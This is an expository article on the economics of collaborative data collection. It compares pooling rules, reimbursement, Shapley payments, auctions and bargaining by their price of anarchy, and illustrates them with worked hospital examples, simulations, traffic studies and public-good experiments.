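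However, every equal contribution between 2.4 and 12 records per hospital is also an equilibrium, if fractions are possible, because no hospital gains much by contributing more than the others. At the lower end, the hospitals collect 60 records in total, the same as under plain pooling. The contract thus lowers the price of stability from 2.6 to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 2.6.

The paper gives a fast method for finding the largest equilibrium, which every owner likes at least as much as any other. The coordinator can ask the owners about their costs and needs, calculate this equilibrium and announce it. Answering honestly is an equilibrium if the coordinator can exclude anyone who supplies less than the announced amount and give no credit for more. Without that power, an owner could understate its willingness to collect so that the plan assigns others more work, then collect more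 itself to claim their extra records.

The largest equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other contributions under the contract would help one owner without hurting another. But its social cost may still be high. Suppose hospitals A, B and C pay €1, €2 and €3 per record. In the only equilibrium, each collects 20 records. The social cost is €300, which is €60 more than under plain pooling, where A collects all the records. A prefers the exchange because its own cost falls from €120 to €80. The group loses because B and C now collect records that cost more than A's.

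### Reimbursing owners

Payments can shift the cost of the work away from the owner that does it. Under the pay-what-you-contribute rule of Procaccia and colleagues, owners describe their data, the coordinator computes a low-cost plan with the linear program described earlier, and each owner gets back exactly what its records cost. Because the work then costs them nothing, owners gain nothing by misdescribing their data to avoid it.

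Reimbursement helps most when the owner with the cheapest data doesn't need the result. In the earlier example where Bob could replace Alice's records at about a fiftieth of the cost, reimbursing Bob lowers the price of stability to 1.

The rule requires known unit costs and a source of money. The coordinator can recover some of the expense by charging each owner a fixed fee that does not depend on what that owner reports. Procaccia and colleagues looked for alternatives among rules in which an owner's report affects its payment only through the planned contributions. For two owners and an approximate plan, they prove that, under certain conditions, reimbursement plus a constant is the only truthful rule of this kind. They conclude that some outside budget or cost sharing is unavoidable.

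### Why Shapley rewards produce too much data

Many proposals pay owners for how useful their data is instead of reimbursing their costs. A popular measure of usefulness is the Shapley value, applied here to the benefit an owner's data adds rather than to the price. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a rule whose payments leave each owner with its Shapley value minus its own costs. The payments add up to zero, so the coordinator needs no budget.

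They prove that this rule never leads to the best outcome if every owner contributes something but less than its maximum. At least one owner then supplies more than it would in any optimal plan. If the owners are identical, the total is also too high.

The averaging causes this. Suppose three identical hospitals can collect records at €1 each, and each hospital loses €3,600/(X + 1) when the pool holds X records. The planner would have them collect about 103 records in total, because one more record would then be worth €1 to the group, which is what it costs. To calculate a hospital's reward for that record, the coordinator also considers cases where the hospital arrives earlier, when the pool is smaller.

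| Order of arrival | Value of one more record to the group |
|---|---|
| Third | €1.00 |
| Second | €2.23 |
| First | €8.66 |
| Average | €3.96 |

The hospital therefore earns almost €4 for a record that costs €1 and adds €1 of value. All three keep collecting until they have about 207 records, twice the optimal number. The social cost is then 1.25 times the optimum, which is higher than under plain pooling.

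This example uses the steepest learning curve that Alkarmi and colleagues' model allows. In their calculations, the loss shrinks when the curve is flatter. They also trained models on images of handwritten digits with three simulated owners. When collecting data was moderately expensive, Shapley payments led to slightly more accurate models but lower welfare, and some owners would have done better alone.

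As an alternative, Alkarmi and colleagues adapt a mechanism that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1979. Each owner proposes contributions for everyone and prices for everyone's data. In equilibrium, the mechanism reimburses each owner's costs and charges it for the data it uses, at a rate equal to the value it would get from a little more data. Every equilibrium is optimal, and the payments again add up to zero. The method needs at least three owners who benefit from each owner's data. Alkarmi and colleagues leave for future work how owners would reach an equilibrium. The outcome can also seem unfair: in one example with unequal owners, one received 80% of its Shapley share and another 139%.

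For identical hospitals, the rules give the following ratios of social cost to the optimal social cost. The Shapley figures use the loss formula with X + 1.

| Rule | 3 hospitals | 25 hospitals | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 1.15 | 2.6 | 5.05 |
| Pool only for those who submit the planned amount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model quality tied to data, to collect as much as possible | 1.7 | 5 | 10 |
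| Noise in proportion to disagreement, recommended equilibrium | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| One-for-one swaps, best equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-for-one swaps, worst equilibrium | 1.15 | 2.6 | 5.05 |
| Shapley payments | 1.25 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

### Buying from owners with private costs

Reimbursement fails if only the owners know their costs, because each would claim that its records are expensive. An auction can deal with this. Suppose a buyer wants 100 records from one of the owners X, Y and Z, whose costs per record are €1, €2 and €5. In a second-price reverse auction, each owner names a price per record, the lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest price.

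An owner's bid determines whether the owner wins but not how much the owner is paid, so an owner can do no better than bid its true cost. A higher bid might lose a profitable sale, and a lower one might win a sale at a loss. X wins, so the records are supplied at a procurement cost of €100, the lowest possible. The buyer pays €200 because Y's bid sets the price at €2.

The price of anarchy is 1 because it compares real costs, and the buyer's extra €100 is a transfer to X. The ratio would stay at 1 whatever the size of the transfer. If Y's unit cost were €4.90, for example, the bill would be €490. A funder with a fixed budget would care about the size of the transfer, since at that price it could afford fewer than half as many records.

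The ratio of 1 also depends on which equilibria count. If Z bid zero while X and Y both bid €6, Z would win at €6 per record, and neither X nor Y could gain by changing its bid. This is a Nash equilibrium with a procurement cost of €500. Economists usually exclude it because each owner's bid is never better than an honest one and sometimes worse. If it is included, the price of anarchy is at least 5.

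A buyer that always wants the cheapest owner can't pay less than €200 if the seller is to be honest about its cost and willing to take part. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that the smallest payment that meets both conditions is one that Roger Myerson described in 1981. It equals the seller's cost plus the profit it could have made by exaggerating that cost. X would still win with any bid up to €2, so it must receive its €100 cost plus another €100.

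Computer scientists study such overpayment under the name "frugality". Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in *Frugal Path Mechanisms* (2002) how large it can become when a buyer needs a chain of sellers. Suppose a researcher needs either all ten regional registries, which cost €1,000 each to supply, or one national registry, which costs €15,000. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard generalisation of the second-price auction, pays each winner the highest price at which the buyer would still have chosen it. For each regional registry that is €6,000, because the other nine cost €9,000. The researcher pays €60,000 for data that costs €10,000 to supply, which is four times the cost of the national registry.

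Frugality results usually compare the bill with the cost of a good alternative, not with the winners' own costs. By that standard, the auction between X, Y and Z is not wasteful, because supplying the records without X would cost €200. Anna Karlin, David Kempe and Tami Tamir later designed auctions for chains of sellers that sometimes choose a chain with higher procurement costs to reduce the bill.

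A buyer that wants to spend less can also buy less. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) studies a buyer that weighs its payments against the error in an estimate and knows only how sellers' costs are distributed. In a nearly optimal auction, the buyer purchases from a single seller and treats that seller's cost c as if it were c + F(c)/f(c), where F(c) is the probability that a seller's cost is at most c and f(c) is the density at c. The extra term reflects the profit that sellers must receive to report their costs honestly.

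If costs are spread evenly between €1 and €5, for example, the buyer treats a €2 record as if it cost €3. It then buys about 18% fewer records than if it knew the seller's cost and paid no more than that. It may also choose the wrong seller. Suppose one seller's records cost €1 and have a variance of 2.5, while another's cost €2 and have a variance of 1. For the same precision, the first seller costs €2.50 and the second €2, but the adjustment raises the second figure to €3, so the buyer picks the first. Inefficiency returns because the buyer minimises its own bill and error rather than the real cost.

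Buyers may not know the quality of the data either. Sellers can offer free samples to prove it, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find conditions under which no seller does. A good sample makes a seller more likely to win, but the buyer also concludes from it that fewer records will be enough. With enough competing sellers, they all give away as many samples as the rules allow.

### Paying for measured value

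Leave-one-out and Data Shapley are two machine-learning methods for measuring how much a dataset improves a model. Leave-one-out compares the model's performance with and without the dataset, and Data Shapley uses the dataset's Shapley value. Fan and colleagues show that using either measure as a price encourages sellers to lie about their costs.

If a seller exaggerates its cost, the market takes less data from it and may take more from others. Leave-one-out pricing bases the seller's payment on the performance of the whole market, including the part that comes from this extra data, but doesn't deduct what the extra data cost. A small exaggeration can therefore raise the seller's profit. VCG payments avoid the problem by subtracting the other sellers' costs.

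In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, Fan and colleagues let one seller choose its most profitable lie. Leave-one-out pricing gave a ratio of 1.02 and Shapley pricing 1.08. These losses are small, but only one seller was lying.

The problem becomes harder if buyers also have private information about what the data is worth to them. Fan and colleagues prove that no mechanism can then guarantee honesty, voluntary participation, an efficient outcome and no subsidy together. A mechanism that guarantees honesty, voluntary participation and no subsidy can be arbitrarily inefficient. For example, at a fixed price of €3 per record, a seller whose records cost nothing would make no sale to a buyer who values them at €2.90. If the data would have eliminated the buyer's losses, the lowest achievable cost is zero and the price of anarchy is infinite. The same fixed price may work well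 for most other pairs of buyers and sellers, so this worst case is a poor guide to the average loss.

### Several buyers for the same data

*Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when several buyers pay the same data sources. A source can measure more precisely by working harder, but the buyers can't observe its effort. Each buyer therefore offers a fixed fee minus a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the source's report and a prediction based on the other sources' reports. If there is only one buyer, it can use this contract to get whatever precision it wants while paying only for the effort involved.

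When there are several buyers, the source chooses one level of effort for all of them and has no reason to add noise for those who pay less. In the model, its precision depends only on the sum of the buyers' penalty rates. If one buyer sets a rate of 10 and another sets zero, both get the same data as if each had set 5. Precision is therefore a public good among the buyers, and each would like the others to pay for it. Buyers who compete with one another have another reason to contribute less, because better data also helps their rivals.

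Westenbroek and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the estimators, there are either no equilibria or infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, the model does not determine which buyer pays for which source. They find that the outcomes are often highly inefficient. A contract that solves the incentive problem between one buyer and its sources can therefore fail once a second buyer arrives. The buyers could avoid this by purchasing jointly, but they would then have to agree on how to divide the cost.

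### Deals between owners

Owners may be able to remove a bad equilibrium by paying each other, without a coordinator. For example, if Z is supplying all 100 records, it can pay X to take over, which leaves them €400 to share. In the coalition-joining game, the town hospital loses more when the clinic leaves than the clinic and the city hospital together gain, so if errors can be converted into money, it can outbid the city hospital and persuade the clinic to stay.

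Such deals work only if each side can verify that the other has kept its promise, and if negotiating costs less than the deal saves. If lawyers charged X and Z more than €400, Z would keep supplying the records. Private information can also prevent a deal. If Z thinks X's records cost only 50 cents each and refuses to pay more than €90, X will decline.

Free-riding is harder to end through bargaining when there are many owners. Suppose one of the 25 hospitals supplies all 60 records and makes a deal with one other. Together they would want about 85 records, which would lower their combined cost from €180 to €170. The other 23 hospitals would gain about €404 without paying anything. If negotiating costs the pair more than €10, they won't make the deal.

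An agreement between all 25 hospitals would save €960, but each hospital would rather stay out while the others sign. If 24 signed, they would collect about 294 records, and the outsider's cost would be only €12, half its cost as a member. The hospitals could solve this with a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. A hospital that refused would then return everyone to plain pooling, where its own cost is at least €60. But the same clause lets any hospital threaten to block the agreement unless the others give it better terms.

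## From a worst-case bound to an expected cost gap

A bound on the price of anarchy covers every game in its class, including examples that mathematicians built to make selfishness as harmful as possible. For a particular coalition, the bound is an upper limit, and the likely cost may be far lower. To estimate that cost, an analyst needs facts about the coalition's own costs and a prediction of how its members will behave.

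### Estimating the gap for 25 hospitals

1. Choose the cost that matters to whoever will use the estimate, and set aside any expense that selfish choices can't change.
2. Find the game that matches what the owners decide: which dataset to buy, where to get work done, how much data to supply, or whom to join.
3. Estimate the lowest cost with full coordination and multiply it by that game's bound. This gives the ceiling.
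4. Put the coalition's own numbers into the model and work out its equilibria.
5. If the equilibria have different costs, judge how likely each one is and take the average.

The 25 identical hospitals, which collect records at €1 each, should be compared on social cost because they can save on data by accepting larger errors. The public-good game fits because they choose how much data to supply. Their lowest achievable social cost is €600. If they also had to pay €10,000 for a platform, that amount would be added after multiplying the €600 by the bound. A bound of 5 would then give a ceiling of €13,000, rather than the €53,000 that results from multiplying the platform cost as well.

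Excluding equilibria with infinite error, Ioannidis and Loiseau proved a bound of n for this kind of game and a tighter bound of √n for costs like the hospitals'. The table compares both with the exact ratio of 2.6.

| Basis | Ratio | Social cost | Gap above €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bound | 25 | €15,000 | €14,400 |
| Sharper bound | 5 | €3,000 | €2,400 |
| Exact ratio | 2.6 | €1,560 | €960 |

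The general bound allows a cost of €600 per hospital, but no hospital would accept that, because it could collect 60 records by itself and bear a cost of only €120. Across 25 hospitals, that comes to €3,000, the same as the sharper bound. When other owners' data can only help, a coordinator can always find an upper bound on the total cost by adding up the costs the owners would bear if they ignored one another.

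All the equilibria of this game have the same social cost, so the fifth step is unnecessary. The ratio of 2.6 depends only on the number of hospitals, but the gap in euros also depends on what data and errors cost. This gap equals (√n − 1)² × √(sc), where n is the number of hospitals, c is the cost per record, and s/X is each hospital's error cost when the pool holds X records. If errors cost the hospitals four times as much, the ratio would stay at 2.6 but the gap would double to €1,920.

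Treating different owners as identical can cause a much larger error. In the earlier variant, one hospital loses €9 per unit of variance and the other 24 lose €1 each, so the average loss is €1.32. An analyst who assigned this average to every hospital would predict a gap of about €1,100. The true gap is about €151, because the hospital that loses €9 collects 180 records for its own benefit.

An existing coalition that knows its current cost but not its optimum can use the bound to calculate the most that coordination could save. If the 25 hospitals now bear a social cost of €1,560, a bound of 5 means that the optimum is at least €312, so coordination could save them at most €1,248. The actual saving is €960.

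### Weighing several equilibria

X, Y and Z need 100 records and can supply them at €1, €2 and €5 per record, respectively. If each is equally likely to end up as the sole supplier, the expected cost is (€100 + €200 + €500)/3, or about €267. This is 2.67 times the €100 minimum, compared with 5 times in the worst case. The expected cost is the same if they split the work at random, as long as each supplies a third of the records on average.

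One argument for equal chances is that the outcome may depend on the order in which the owners decide. If they take turns and don't look ahead, the first supplies all 100 records, because nobody else has supplied any yet. If they do look ahead, the first two supply nothing and leave all 100 to the last. Either way, a random order gives each owner a one-in-three chance of supplying all the records.

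A coordinator can shift these odds by proposing X as the supplier. If the proposal succeeds 80% of the time, and Y and Z each become the supplier 10% of the time, the expected cost falls to €150.

Equal chances would be the wrong assumption without a sharp target. Z can end up as the supplier only because 99 records are worth nothing to the group, so Z can't cut back a little and let X make up part of the difference. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, study owners who gain something from every extra record. They prove that if two owners can collect the same kinds of data at different unit costs, the one with the higher cost supplies nothing in any pure equilibrium. In such a game, X would always be the supplier, and any loss would come from X supplying too little.

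Whether to plan for the average or the worst case depends on the decision. Suppose a coordinator charges €200 to make sure X does the work. The expected saving is €167, so the owners should decline if they can absorb a bad outcome. If a bill of €500 would end the project, the fee may be worth paying.

### A simulation with four participants

In small examples, the ratio is often well below the bound. In the coalition-joining game, it was 1.0045 and the bound was 9. In July 2026, Hasan published a more systematic test that used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. Each of four simulated participants held between 800 and 3,200 photos, with its own mix of categories. Hasan generated five such cases and, in each, trained a model 25 times for every possible coalition, a total of 1,875 training runs. Four participants can be divided into groups in only 15 ways, so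 Hasan could check every one for stability and welfare.

In the main setting, each of the five cases had exactly one stable grouping, and it was always the best one, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability, measured on welfare, were both 1. But the best grouping was little better than having everyone work alone. Working alone was itself the best arrangement in three of the cases, and across all five it lost only about 3% of the best possible welfare. Putting all four participants in one coalition would have lost 26%.

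The result also depended on payments that Hasan designed to make stable groupings exist. When the members of each coalition instead split its surplus equally, three of the five cases had no stable grouping. In all of Hasan's simulations of those cases, the participants kept changing groups in a cycle. The price of anarchy is undefined without a stable grouping, so a forecast would have to average the welfare over the cycle.

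Hasan then cut the value of accuracy to a fifth. In two cases, one participant could no longer cover its costs even by working alone, so Hasan excluded those cases. In the other three, the best possible welfare was 1.04, 1.23 and 1.29 times that of the best stable grouping, a loss of up to 22.5%. These figures are less certain, because when Hasan resampled the training results, the same grouping came out as optimal only 30% to 55% of the time.

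Hasan's bound on the price of stability is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the coordinator's surplus at the optimum as a share of total welfare. In one case δ was 0.92, which gives a bound of 12.7, but the actual price of stability was 1. Allowing much larger rewards for good pairings cut δ to 0.52 and the bound to 2.1, yet the actual price of stability rose to 1.18. A coordinator who chose between the two payment schemes by comparing their bounds would have picked the worse one. In the three cases where accuracy had low value, δ was above 1, so the theorem gave no bound.

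### Measurements from road traffic

Owners who share annotators or computing clusters are playing a congestion game. Researchers have measured the effects of selfish choices in the best-known congestion game, road traffic. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from sensors that Singapore students carried on their way to school. They divided the students' total travel time by the total time Google Directions gave for the best available trips.

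The ratio was 1.11 if Google's travel times were for heavy traffic and 1.22 if they were for light traffic. It was about 1 for public transport and between 1.40 and 1.94 for cars. The theoretical bound is 2.15 for a common model of road delays, in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic.

However, Google's times are not a planner's optimum. The heavy-traffic times already include congestion that selfish drivers cause, and the light-traffic times may be better than any planner could achieve at rush hour. The students' times also include poor choices of route. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same means of transport. Among those who were not the fastest in their group, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. In an equilibrium, all the students in a group would have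 taken about the same time.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, avoid the first problem by using traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to model the road network and where drivers want to go. They can then compare the total travel time under selfish routing with the lowest possible total. A coalition that keeps records of its queues could do the same.

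The ratio also changes with the amount of traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes studies of Boston, London and New York in which the ratio was 1 in light traffic, fluctuated at intermediate levels and returned to 1 in heavy traffic. It changes similarly for the labelling pool in the earlier version of Pigou's example, where in-house labelling costs a clinic €100 and the pool costs each user 10 cents for every clinic that uses it.

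| Clinics | Total cost of selfish choices | Lowest total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €25,000 | €25,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | €100,000 | €75,000 | 1.33 |
| 4,000 | €400,000 | €375,000 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | €1,000,000 | €975,000 | 1.03 |

With 500 clinics, the pool has so little congestion that even a planner would send everyone there, so selfish choices waste nothing. With 4,000 or 10,000, most clinics have to work in-house with or without a planner. Selfish choices still waste €25,000, the same as with 1,000 clinics, but that is a smaller share of the total cost. A ratio close to 1 when there are many clinics therefore doesn't mean that coordination would save little money.

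A busy system does not guarantee a low ratio either. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) prove that if costs are polynomial, the ratio approaches 1 in both light and heavy traffic, whatever the shape of the network. But they construct a three-link network with smooth, non-polynomial costs where the ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin at every level of traffic.

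Pigou's example reaches 4/3 only because in-house work costs as much as a full pool. If in-house labelling cost each of the 1,000 clinics €150 instead of €100, the ratio would be 1.07, and if it cost €50, the ratio would be 1.14. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) finds that adding one natural feature of real traffic to a model excludes worst-case networks of Pigou's kind, which allows smaller worst-case bounds.

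### What people contribute in experiments

Equilibrium models may also be too pessimistic about people. In the standard laboratory public-good game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but a player gets back only part of each dollar they contribute, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing.

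*Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* (Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund) reports that players typically start by contributing about half of their money and contribute less as they repeat the game. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), 616 participants played the game in groups of four. Among players who saw their own earnings after each round, average contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds. Contributions fell more slowly among players who saw only what the others had contributed. This suggests that many people contributed at first because they misunderstood the game, and stopped when they saw what it was costing them.

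Other settings produce much more cooperation. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, varying features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. When players could not punish each other, they contributed 73% to 74% of their money on average, compared with a selfish prediction of zero, and achieved about 71% of the possible gain from cooperation.

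When players could pay to fine one another, contributions rose to about 80%, but the share of the gain they achieved fell to 63–68% because fines cost both sides money. The effect ranged from a 44% fall to a 43% rise across settings. A coalition that penalises members for contributing too little may therefore get more data and still be worse off.

In most of these games, purely selfish players would contribute nothing, whereas the 25 hospitals would collect 60 records even if they were entirely selfish. Experiments in which selfish players would also contribute something are a closer match. In several that Menietti and colleagues review, players contributed about half of their money, whether the predicted selfish contribution was 20%, 25%, 35% or 50%. The payoffs in these games were hard to understand. When Menietti and colleagues used a simpler payoff structure, contributions moved towards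 the selfish prediction as players gained experience. Hospitals that know what their data costs and what they gain from it may therefore behave more like the model than first-time players do.

Even modest overcontribution would shrink the gap considerably, because the first extra records reduce the error most. Suppose that the 25 hospitals started 49% of the way from the selfish total of 60 records to the optimal 300, and later fell back to 18%. Their social cost would start at 1.14 times the optimum and rise to 1.63 times, still well below the 2.6 times at the selfish total. This is only an illustration, since the 49% and 18% come from laboratory play of a different game with small stakes.

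Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, studied higher stakes over a longer period, following 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. If a group failed to repay its loan in full, every member lost access to future credit, so the groups faced an all-or-nothing target like that of X, Y and Z. Repayment started high and declined over the course of each loan. It jumped by about 4 percentage points when a new loan began and staff reminded members of their responsibilities, but it declined faster after each restart.

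Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading effort and motivation rather than to learning. Whichever explanation is right, a data coalition that forecasts from its first few months will probably overestimate how much data it will get later.

Some of the groups repaid part of a loan and still lost their credit. If X, Y and Z stopped at 90 records, they too would have paid for data and still lost €600 each for missing the target. That outcome is worse than any pure equilibrium, so €500 is an upper bound only if the owners reach one. The 5/2 bound for congestion games is safer because it also covers owners who keep learning and never settle on fixed choices.

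### Mistakes in using the bounds

A bound proved for one game may not hold in another. Donahue and Kleinberg proved their bound of 9 for owners who already hold their data and choose only whom to pool it with. If 400 identical hospitals can also choose how much data to collect, the ratio is about 10. Even in the game it was proved for, a bound may be well above the actual ratio. For example, the ratio is 1 when every owner has enough data to do best alone.

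Another mistake is to apply a bound on social cost to the data budget. The 25 selfish hospitals spend €60 on data, but multiplying the planner's €300 by the bound of 5 suggests they might spend €1,500. Roussillon and colleagues distinguish between the population, which bears the total cost, and the analyst, who cares about the accuracy of the estimate. A researcher who only wants a good estimate should calculate the loss of accuracy directly.

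Huang and colleagues prove that selfish owners with equal unit costs collect data efficiently if they all use the D-criterion, a measure of accuracy. By "efficiently" they mean that the owners collect the right mix of data, not necessarily the right amount. If 25 owners in this model all wanted the same estimate, they would collect only a twenty-fifth of what a planner would.

The price of stability limits only the cost of the best equilibrium, so it is not a worst-case bound. For ten owners choosing between datasets, the limit is about 2.93 times the cost of the cheapest plan. If that plan costs €10,000, the best equilibrium costs at most about €29,300, but the worst equilibrium in the earlier example with two vendors costs €100,000.

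The bounds of n and √n that Ioannidis and Loiseau proved are also bounds on the price of stability. They hold for every equilibrium of the 25 hospitals' game, because any one hospital would start collecting if the pool were empty. But if 25 patients with one measurement each want to know how recovery time changes with age, the bound of 5 holds for every equilibrium only if something rules out the one in which nobody contributes and the error is infinite.
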